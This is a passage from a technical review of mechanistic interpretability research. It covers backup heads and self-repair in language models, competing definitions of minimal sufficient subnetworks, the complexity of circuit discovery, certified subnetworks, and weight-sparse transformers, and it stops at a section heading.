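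With the three name movers as the removed set, the remaining 141 heads can be ranked by conditional co-ablation, and the ranking compared with the eight known backups. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best slope score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
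| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Change in the slope score after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Heads that always mattered still rank high if effects are measured only after the removal. Most of the gain comes from subtracting the effect each head had before the removal. The choice of score matters less, since the change in a slope score works almost as well. Adding up only the pair interactions gives an AUC of 0.927, so higher-order interactions seem to play a small part in this circuit. Computing this sum takes 567 runs through the prompts, compared with 283 for conditional co-ablation.

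The correlation score does well even when no units have been removed. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that treat each unit separately, but it weakens any claim that the intact model contains no trace of its backups.

An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many mistakes near the top of the ranking, because only eight of the 141 heads count as backups. Four of the eight rank in the top eight, and about six in the top 20.

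The test is also partly circular, because Wang's group chose the backups for favouring the right name after the name movers were removed, and conditional co-ablation looks for heads whose effect grows after the same removal. The paper therefore builds another list from the intact model alone, made up of five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little directly. Conditional co-ablation finds these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how Wang's group chose the labels.

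The experimenters tested whether any large disturbance would expose the same heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. When the name movers were removed, the AUC was 0.909 even among only the heads in layers 9 to 11, where all the backups lie. The AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 under four different replacement rules.

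To test whether the high-scoring heads do the compensating, which the results so far don't show, the experimenters removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they couldn't respond. Holding the eight known backups reduced the margin by a further 0.57, and holding the eight highest-scoring heads reduced it by 0.90. Holding eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, though the random sets varied widely. The high-scoring heads therefore account for part of the recovery.

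They also help with a test that Wang's group call completeness. A circuit is complete if removing any part of it changes the circuit's behaviour as it changes the full model's. A circuit that lacks the backups fails this test because it collapses without its name movers, while the full model keeps working. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to such a circuit cut the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. Choosing eight heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, cut it to 0.18, even though only one of them was a known backup, so a good result on this test doesn't prove that the right heads are in the circuit.

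Evidence from other models is more limited because none of them has a labelled set of backups. In GPT-2 small, the paper compares the score with compensation measured by holding heads fixed, across four kinds of head and three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 combinations but averaged only 0.12.

The paper also tests induction heads in eight other models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In every model, removing the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads that had high conditional scores did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times as great. However, choosing the ten heads by a slope score from the intact model gave a ratio of 6.86, and greater damage doesn't prove that the extra heads were backups. The evidence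 for preferring conditional scores to intact-model scores therefore comes mainly from one circuit in one small model. The method also requires already knowing the main units, since someone must specify which ones to remove first.

### Compensation in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang's group guessed that it came from training with dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced the output of a layer in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

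The later layers did this in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more to the answer than before. Late blocks of neurons, which normally push down the model's preferred answer, pushed less. McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to separate the two. Its output is x + f, where x normally has the value u and an ablation sets it to 0:

| | f while x = u | f when x = 0 | Output in both cases |
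|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u |

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both rows. With erasure, f was already opposing x and stops when x is removed, whereas in self-repair f was inactive and starts supplying what x did. In the real model, the balance between erasure and self-repair shifted with depth. Compensation was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it was reduced erasure.

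Erasure differs from the cancellation between h3 and h4, where h4 keeps subtracting after h3 is removed. An erasing component takes its input from the component it opposes, so removing the opposed component eliminates both effects.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They define self-repair as how much less the correct token's logit falls when a head is removed than the head's direct contribution predicts. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, but removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. For the same head, the rest of the model might make up for little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

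Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides its final vector of activations by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so what remains is divided by a smaller number. Suppose the contributions to one logit add up to 10 and the divisor is 5, which gives a logit of 2. Removing a contribution of 1 would lower the logit by 0.2 if the divisor stayed the same. If the divisor also falls to 4.7, the new logit is 9/4.7, or about 1.91, so the logit falls by only 0.09. On the tokens where a head contributed most, this rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of its contribution in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

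Rescaling doesn't explain the backups in the name task. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the divisors at their original values, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to individual neurons that erase part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so it lowers the logit by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. Because the neurons differed from prompt to prompt, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

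They also observed that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, even when no head has been removed. "Backup" may therefore describe what these heads do in one task rather than what they are for. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that whichever does it first leaves a signal that the job is done. Removing that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. They offer this as a hypothesis and note evidence against it, such as their impression that induction heads are not repaired in this way.

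### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed the kind of single explanation for backup behavior that Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They argue that later units oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength even before ablation, and that ablating the signal removes this opposition rather than switching anything on.

An ordinary ablation compares two conditions, with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad's group therefore varied the signal in steps. They worked with pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and with the one or two "core" neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict. If a core neuron has activation a on the statement being tested and a′ on its partner, then setting it to a value v amounts to a dose of

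λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, so its midpoint is 4. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for a false statement. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the "false" signal instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to the mean puts it near the midpoint on average, but the dose can still be extreme for pairs with similar activations, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in this work.

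At each dose, Ahmad's group measured how much every later unit contributed to the verdict. They did this by giving the unit the activation that it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed to match, and recording the drop in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Their law says that the contribution of unit r is a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

The constant own_r is what the unit contributes at the neutral dose, and γ_r is how strongly it follows the core. If γ_r is negative, the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens and is called a counterweight. If γ_r is positive, it is called a relay. For one counterweight in the Mistral model, the fitted line for true statements gives −0.80 at a dose of 1, −0.40 at 0 and almost 0 at −1. This neuron stops opposing the core when the core fails, rather than becoming active.

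Of the 81 units they tested in four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at the intermediate doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. Slopes also tended to be steeper for units whose incoming weights align more closely with the core's outgoing weights, which supports the claim that the connection is there before any ablation.

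The law has clear limits, most of which Ahmad's group state themselves. A quadratic curve fits the intermediate doses considerably better than the line, although the curvature is small. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten out and no longer follow the line. The main experiments cover one task and read the verdict at one position. The group chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the units are not a random sample.

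They also tested the law on GPT-2 small's name task, taking heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed it, all as counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope at −0.886, seven times as steep as the next. Five of the seven heads that they class as backups followed the law, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The other two, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded.

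### A switch or a release

The two accounts use different language, but in both, later components contribute differently once an important one is gone, so measuring the damage from removing a component in the intact network can greatly underestimate its importance. The response is also gradual in both. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* turned the name movers down by a quarter at a time, the average damage from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

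A straight line doesn't rule out a backup, although Ahmad's group treat one as evidence against a switch because a unit that switches on should stay at its resting level for a while and then rise. In the opening example, if a and b are both 1 and a is turned down to some fraction α, the output remains 1, and the effect of then removing b is 1 − α. This is a straight line with no threshold, yet b is a perfect backup that has no effect in the intact network. Averaging across prompts can also hide a switch, because a unit that switched on at a different dose for each prompt would produce a smooth line.

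The accounts differ on what the unit does before anything is removed. A counterweight, like those found in Mistral, already opposes the signal, while a dormant backup is inactive. Ahmad's group concede that a unit which is near zero in the intact model and active only under ablation would be "genuine gating", and that their results don't rule it out. The backups in GPT-2 small don't fit either description neatly, because they are already active and, as a group, support the right name. Removing one lowers the margin by about 0.05 on average, and together they contribute 0.57 towards that name.

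The results conflict most directly on head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as its example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are deleted. In Ahmad's experiment, the same head hardly responds. But the first experiment deletes three name movers, while the second adjusts two of them and does not intervene on 10.0. The first also measures only the head's direct contribution, while the second includes its influence through later components.

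A deeper reason may be that 10.6 responds to the absence of any copied name, as Rushing and Nanda's hypothesis would suggest. The dose axis changes only the parts of the activations that differ between the two prompts in a pair, so at a dose of −1 the name movers still copy a name, though it is the wrong one. Deleting the name movers would then activate 10.6, but exchanging the names would not.

An experiment could settle this by turning all three name movers down to zero in small steps and measuring 10.6's direct and total contributions on individual prompts. If its total contribution stayed flat, the rise in its direct contribution would matter little to the answer. If the total contribution started near zero and then grew, 10.6 would be a backup that the dose axis had missed.

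Holding the negative name mover 10.7 at its intact output, separately from the backups, would show how much of the recovery comes from that head opposing the answer less. One result suggests that the share is large. When the experimenters chose eight heads by the change in their direct contributions, the set repeatedly included 10.7, and holding those eight heads at their intact outputs reduced the margin by 1.62, compared with 0.57 for the known backups. The name circuit probably contains both mechanisms, with the known backups accounting for the smaller part of the repair.

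## What "minimal" means and how hard it is to reach

An experimenter who removes units from the five-unit network one at a time, and allows no error, can delete only h5. Yet h1 and h2 are enough on their own, because h3 and h4 cancel each other. Either the four remaining units or just h1 and h2 could count as minimal, depending on the definition.

### Four definitions

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives four definitions of "minimal", all of which start with a subnetwork that is sufficient by the experimenter's chosen standard.

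- The subnetwork is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one unit whose removal makes it insufficient.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single unit makes it insufficient.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of units makes it insufficient.
- It is cardinally minimal if no sufficient subnetwork has fewer units.

As long as an empty network fails the test, a subnetwork that meets one of these definitions also meets every definition above it in the list.

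Their example network has six units and two binary inputs, and its output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of all six units. The XOR of several binary values is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so two equal values cancel. Unit v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 both output x1, v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2, and v6 always outputs 0. The two pairs cancel, which leaves x2 as the output. A removed unit counts as 0, and a sufficient subnetwork has to match the full network on all four combinations of inputs. The table gives an example of each definition from both networks:

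| Strictest definition met | XOR network | Five-unit network, no error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v1 to v6 | h1 to h5 |
| Locally minimal | v1, v2, v3 | h1, h2, h3, h4 |
| Subset-minimal | v2, v4 | (none) |
| Cardinally minimal | v1 | h1, h2 |

Unit v1 is sufficient by itself. Units v2 and v4 are sufficient together, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2, but neither is sufficient alone. Both {v1} and {v2, v4} are therefore subset-minimal, although they differ in size and share no units. They would also lead to different explanations of the network, with v1 copying x2, and v2 and v4 mixing x1 into x2 and then removing x1. Of the 64 possible sets of units, 16 are sufficient and five are subset-minimal.

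The set v1 to v5 is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five units changes the output. Hadad and colleagues instead give it as their example of a set that is quasi-minimal but meets no stricter definition. The full network is a better example, because v6 can be removed without changing the output.

### What each search guarantees

The fastest search, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), puts the units in a fixed order and looks for a point where removing one more unit makes the network insufficient. Such a point must exist because the network is sufficient with no units removed and insufficient with all of them removed. The method starts by removing the first half of the list. If the remaining units are sufficient, it searches the second half for the point, and otherwise it searches the first half.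 It keeps halving the range until it finds a single unit that is indispensable to the subnetwork that remains.

A greedy pass instead tests every unit once and removes it if the rest is still sufficient. Repeated passes continue until a whole pass removes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove what each procedure guarantees:

| Search | Guarantee | Checks for n units | Checks for VGG-16's 4,224 filters |
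|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | Ends at a quasi-minimal subnetwork | About log₂ n | 13 |
| One greedy pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal subnetwork | n | 4,224 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Ends at a locally minimal subnetwork | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 8.9 million |

A second pass can help because removing one unit may make another dispensable. Suppose the five-unit network has an error tolerance of 0.4 and the experimenter tests the units in the order h5, h4, h3, h2, h1. The first pass removes h5 and h2, which leaves h1, h3 and h4 with an error of 0.125. The second pass removes h4, which raises the error only to 0.375, and then h3, which brings the error back to 0.125 and leaves only h1.

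With no error allowed, extra passes don't help, because neither h3 nor h4 can be removed while the other remains. The halving search can do better by luck. If the order is h3, h4, h5, h1, h2, its first check removes h3 and h4 together, and after three checks it ends at h1 and h2. If the order starts with h5 and h1, it ends at the same four units as greedy removal.

The gap in size between the subnetwork found by greedy removal and the smallest sufficient one can be arbitrarily large. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that outputs x for inputs between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, and any number of pairs can be added, each contributing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0. With 100 such pairs, greedy removal keeps all 201 units, although one is enough.

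### When adding units never does harm

Greedy removal fails in these examples because adding a unit to a sufficient subnetwork can make it insufficient. In the five-unit network, the subnetwork of h1 and h2 has an error of 0, and adding h3 raises the error to 0.5. A standard of sufficiency is monotonic if every set containing a sufficient subnetwork is also sufficient.

With a monotonic standard, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal subnetwork. Any smaller subset of the final set C lacks some unit u in C. The search kept u because, when it tested u, the remaining units were insufficient without it. Those remaining units included all of C except u, so they included the whole smaller subset. By monotonicity, that subset is insufficient too.

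Most of the usual tests are not monotonic, so Hadad and colleagues construct one that is. Their test requires the subnetwork to stay within the tolerance for every input in some region, and for all the replacement values that the removed units could produce in that region or a wider one. Putting a unit back restores its true activation, which the test already covered, so this can't cause a new failure.

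The argument also requires that any values units can take separately can occur together. Redundant and cancelling units violate this condition. Since h3 and h4 always agree, for example, h3 = 1 never occurs with h4 = 0. An experimenter could restore monotonicity by testing such impossible combinations as well, but then h1 and h2 would no longer pass, because h3 = 1 with h4 = 0 adds 1 to the output. Greedy removal would again end at h1, h2, h3 and h4, which would now count as subset-minimal only because the stricter test treats the cancelling pair as needed.

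### Blocking sets and a lower bound

Even a subset-minimal subnetwork may be larger than necessary, as the pair v2 and v4 is. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find out how far a result is from the smallest possible size. A blocking set is a group of units from which every sufficient subnetwork must include at least one.

Take the pair of backups a and b, which both output x1, and add a unit c that outputs x2. The network computes

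min(1, a + b) + c

If removed units are replaced with zero and no error is allowed, removing c breaks the network, so {c} is a blocking set. Removing a or b alone does not break it, but removing both does, so {a, b} is also a blocking set. A sufficient subnetwork must therefore include c and at least one of a and b, so it needs at least two units. Since {a, c} passes the test, it is cardinally minimal.

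The general method removes single units, then pairs, then larger groups, and records the groups whose removal breaks the network. It then computes the smallest set that contains at least one unit from each recorded group. This is itself a hard problem, but modern solvers can often solve it. If the set passes the test for sufficiency, it is the smallest possible sufficient subnetwork. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, because any sufficient subnetwork must include at least one unit from every group found so far, and possibly from groups not yet found.

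This also depends on monotonicity. In the five-unit network, with zero as the replacement, removing any one of h1 to h4 breaks the exact match. The method would therefore give a lower bound of four units for any sufficient subnetwork, although two are enough.

### Certified subnetworks

A subnetwork that matches the full network on a few images may differ from it on slightly altered ones. Hadad and colleagues used formal verification to rule this out. They connected the full network and a candidate subnetwork to a shared input and gave the pair to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a region makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. A greedy pass removed a unit only if the verifier could certify the subnetwork that remained. For comparison, they ran the same pass but checked only the original images.

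They used four small vision models, trained on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each subnetwork had to match the full model on a batch of three images, from a single class in the three classification tasks. The table gives averages over at least 100 batches per model, with zero as the replacement:

| Model and number of units | Size found by sampling | Faithful on all nearby inputs | Certified size | Time to certify |
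|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified subnetworks were faithful on nearby inputs in 100 per cent of cases, as the search method guaranteed. They needed only one to three extra units on average, but finding them took much longer than sampling, which took less than half a second. The requirement for faithfulness was also modest. On MNIST, each pixel could change by at most 0.01, and the score for the right digit could differ by up to 2.

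Hadad and colleagues tested sensitivity to the replacement values by keeping the image fixed and letting the removed units take any activations that the full network produces on nearby images. On MNIST, subnetworks found with zero replacement averaged 20.0 units and passed this test in 58.0 per cent of cases. Those found with mean replacement averaged 19.2 units and passed in 55.7 per cent. Certified subnetworks averaged 17.0 units. On CIFAR-10, the pass rates were 46.4 per cent for zero and 33.3 per cent for means, but these rates exclude the 31 per cent of cases in which the verifier timed out. Certifying a CIFAR-10 subnetwork took about an hour and a half.

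The certified MNIST subnetworks were smaller despite meeting a stricter standard, probably because a removed unit's activation on a nearly identical image carries almost the same information as its true activation. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the removed units' replacement values approach their true ones, and eventually even an empty subnetwork would meet the standard. Consistent with this, the certified subnetworks grew from 11.3 units to 23.2 when the largest allowed change to a pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05. The sizes therefore measure how many units must respond to small changes in the image, which may be far fewer than the network needs to recognise the digit.

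A last experiment on 50 MNIST images required subnetworks to pass both tests at once. Halving was the fastest search and left the largest subnetworks, while a greedy pass took longer and left smaller ones. Searching for blocking sets of up to three units took longest, since 34 units form 6,579 such groups. Some greedy results matched their lower bounds and none fell below them, so greedy removal sometimes found the smallest subnetwork possible. That conclusion assumes the monotonicity condition, which correlated units in a trained network are unlikely to meet exactly. Hadad and colleagues excluded one run that still passed after every unit was removed.

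None of this has yet been done on large models. The MNIST network has about 10,500 parameters and 34 units, including the ten outputs. Hadad and colleagues expect the method to scale as verifiers improve, but they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

### Why no fast search can be reliable

Trying every set of units would always find the smallest sufficient subnetwork, but 34 units already form about 17 billion sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for ordinary layered networks, deciding whether a sufficient subnetwork of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

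The proof uses the puzzle of deciding, from a list of who knows whom, whether there are k people who all know one another. It turns the puzzle into a network with an input unit, one unit for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and an output unit. The input activates every person's unit, and a pair's unit activates only if the units for both people are active. The output turns on when at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are active, which is the number of pairs among k people.

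For k = 3, the smallest subnetwork that could turn the output on has eight units: the input, the output, three people and three pairs. It exists only if three people all know one another. A fast way to find small sufficient subnetworks would therefore also quickly solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete. Since this network has only four layers, the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

If the subnetwork has to match the full network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still. Accepting a slightly larger subnetwork doesn't help much, because no fast method can guarantee one within a fixed number of units of the smallest. But finding a quasi-minimal subnetwork for one input is easy. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is why removing components one at a time often gives interesting results, but also why those results can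 contain many unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to search than one built to encode a puzzle. Redundancy, for example, makes more subnetworks sufficient, so there are more for a search to find. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy also produces competing explanations of the same behaviour.

### More than one minimal answer

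Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted competing circuits in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two inputs, then tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They also interpreted the units as logic gates, and on average about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit.

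Wider networks had many more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced this number, at least up to four functions. This suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity.

The count of 85 overstates the number of minimal circuits, because adding an irrelevant part to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one. They also doubt that a difference of one unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. For a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

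Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could complete the name task, with a penalty for reusing connections from sets they had already found. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections across the two sets.

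Chen's group conclude that each set independently supports the task during normal operation. However, when they removed the first set, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, although about 93 per cent of the second set was still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If the second explanation is right, sufficiency in GPT-2 is not monotonic, and the second set may tell us little about how the intact model chooses a name. The group also found a set of just three connections that performs the task, and they could still find other good sets after removing any one of the three.

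Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the smallest group of neurons that changes an answer, which is closer to a blocking set than to a sufficient subnetwork. Each question took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This often made the model rank the first step's answer, such as Simba, above the correct one.

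Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons showed that the full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest group that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data.

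A stricter definition of minimality can't remove this kind of ambiguity. If a and b are perfect backups for each other, {a} and {b} are both as small as possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions on the network. Removing a and b separately and then together would be one such intervention.

Researchers disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation could be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do or helps someone control it. This argument is strongest when the competing circuits behave alike. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own set of circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

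### What the size depends on

Even the smallest possible size is not a property of the network alone. The MNIST results from Hadad and colleagues show how far it moves with the tolerance and the measure of error:

| Measure of error | Tolerance | Size found by sampling | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the right digit | 0.5 | 19.7 | 22.0 |
| Score for the right digit | 2 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
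| Score for the right digit | 3 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Lead of the top digit over the runner-up | Half the original lead | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| Largest error in any digit's score | 4 | 25.6 | 28.1 |

The same network seems to need about five units or about 28, depending on the row and column. Part of the difference is trivial, because the other nine output units can be removed without affecting the correct digit's score when only that score counts, but they mostly have to stay when every score counts.

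The subnetwork's size also depends on what counts as one unit. If an experimenter treats h3 and h4 as a single unit, greedy removal deletes them in one step and finds the best answer, h1 and h2. If the experimenter groups h2 with h3 instead, greedy removal keeps all four. As with lottery tickets, a subnetwork with few connections can still contain many units. The 1,158 connections that Chen's group found are 3.6 per cent of GPT-2's total, but they would be enough for about seven per unit across its 156 attention heads and neuron blocks.

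Finally, the smallest sufficient subnetwork depends on the examples used to test it. If x1 and x2 agreed on every example, h3 alone would match the target exactly and be the smallest sufficient subnetwork, even though h4 always cancels it in the full network. Adding one example on which the inputs differ would rule it out. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that discovered circuits can change substantially when the examples of a concept are swapped for equivalent ones.

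## Whether the surviving subnetwork computes as the full network does

A subnetwork can give the same answers as the full network but compute them differently. The small network of units m, g and s, used earlier to show what a fitted constant can hide, is an example. With m and g set to zero, s produces every correct answer, although in the full network g always keeps s at 0.

Searching through many subnetworks makes it more likely that one will give the right answers by chance. A test with 20 yes-or-no examples has about a million possible sets of answers, and a network with 34 units has about 17 billion subsets of units. If every subset answered at random, about 16,000 of them would get all 20 examples right. Real subsets don't answer at random, and more examples would rule out most of the lucky ones. But a search that selects only for small size and correct answers doesn't favour subsets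 that work as the full network does.

### Units that were off in the full network

In 2021, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this can happen in a large image classifier. They examined a common method for finding the units behind a network's response to one image, which keeps a limited number of units and matches the full network's output as closely as possible.

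In a network of ReLU units, many units output zero on any given image. Khakzar's group call these dead neurons, and prove that their Shapley value for that image is zero. Removing an active unit changes the inputs to the next layer, however, and that can switch a dead neuron on. Their greedy procedure exploits this on purpose:

1. Score each unit by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, ignoring the sign.
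2. Remove the lowest-scoring units, but skip any unit with a score of exactly zero.
3. Rescore the remaining units and repeat until few enough are left.

An ordinary greedy procedure would remove dead units first. A procedure that skips them leaves them in the network, where they can become active later. When Khakzar and colleagues skipped dead units while removing 90 per cent of VGG-16's units for each of 1,000 ImageNet images, about 69 per cent of the remaining units had been dead in the full network.

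The procedure was designed to select irrelevant units, so the result shows what the objective permits, not how often ordinary pruning selects such units. A further test therefore used a published method that learns an adjustable gate for each unit. When all the gates started at 1, about 8 per cent of the selected units had been dead. When the gates started at random values, the selection differed much more from the set of units that had been active.

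Some of these dead neurons may be dormant backups, but they played no part in the response that the experimenter wanted to explain.

Khakzar's group recommend selecting units by their estimated contribution to the output, which is always zero for a dead neuron. To compare methods, they generated images that produced the strongest response with only the selected units enabled. For a photograph of figs, selecting by contribution produced images of figs, while most of the pruning methods produced images close to noise. But selecting by contribution doesn't ensure that the chosen units can reproduce the output alone. In their mathematical analysis of the selected units, the group held all the other units at their original values instead of removing them.

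### Training a network to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the network instead of the search. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), training transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually tightening this limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so Gao's group expected each concept to end up in a few units with readable connections.

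They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a string or a set.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen error, with the model's weights frozen. The units in these circuits are very small. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the channels that connect the layers. Every unit i has a mask, an on-off switch controlled by an adjustable number τᵢ. If xᵢ is the unit's activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training data, the rest of the network receives

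H(τᵢ)·xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))·x̄ᵢ

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The search adjusts all the τ values together to minimise

task error + k · (number of units switched on)

where k sets the penalty for each extra unit. Since H is flat except for one jump, its slope gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. This search found far smaller circuits than ranking the units by a slope estimate. One reason may be that learned masks depend on which other units are on, while a single ranking from the intact model does not.

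The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. To reach it, Gao's group also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's final output, but they say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. Two neurons near the start of the model respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

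When Gao's group removed each circuit, performance collapsed, so the full model depends on those units. But the units may not do the same thing there as in the isolated circuit, because a unit could be necessary for one reason and sufficient for another.

Their best evidence on that point comes from predicting the model's mistakes. To close a list in Python, the model must determine whether the list is inside another list. In the circuit for this task, a detector responds to opening brackets, one attention head averages the detector's output over all preceding tokens, and another head compares the average with a threshold.

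Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the circuit would classify it as a simple list. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists. It should also classify a simple list as nested if an earlier comment contains stray opening brackets.

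The full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. A circuit that got the right answers by a different method would be unlikely to predict such specific errors in the full model.

However, this evidence covers only three tasks, which Gao's group studied by hand and chose because the circuits looked simple. For the bracket task, they manually removed some redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate, a step they warn can hide complexity if used carelessly. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the group don't expect to build leading models this way. In a preliminary attempt to transfer the findings to dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation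 mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

### Drori's four tests

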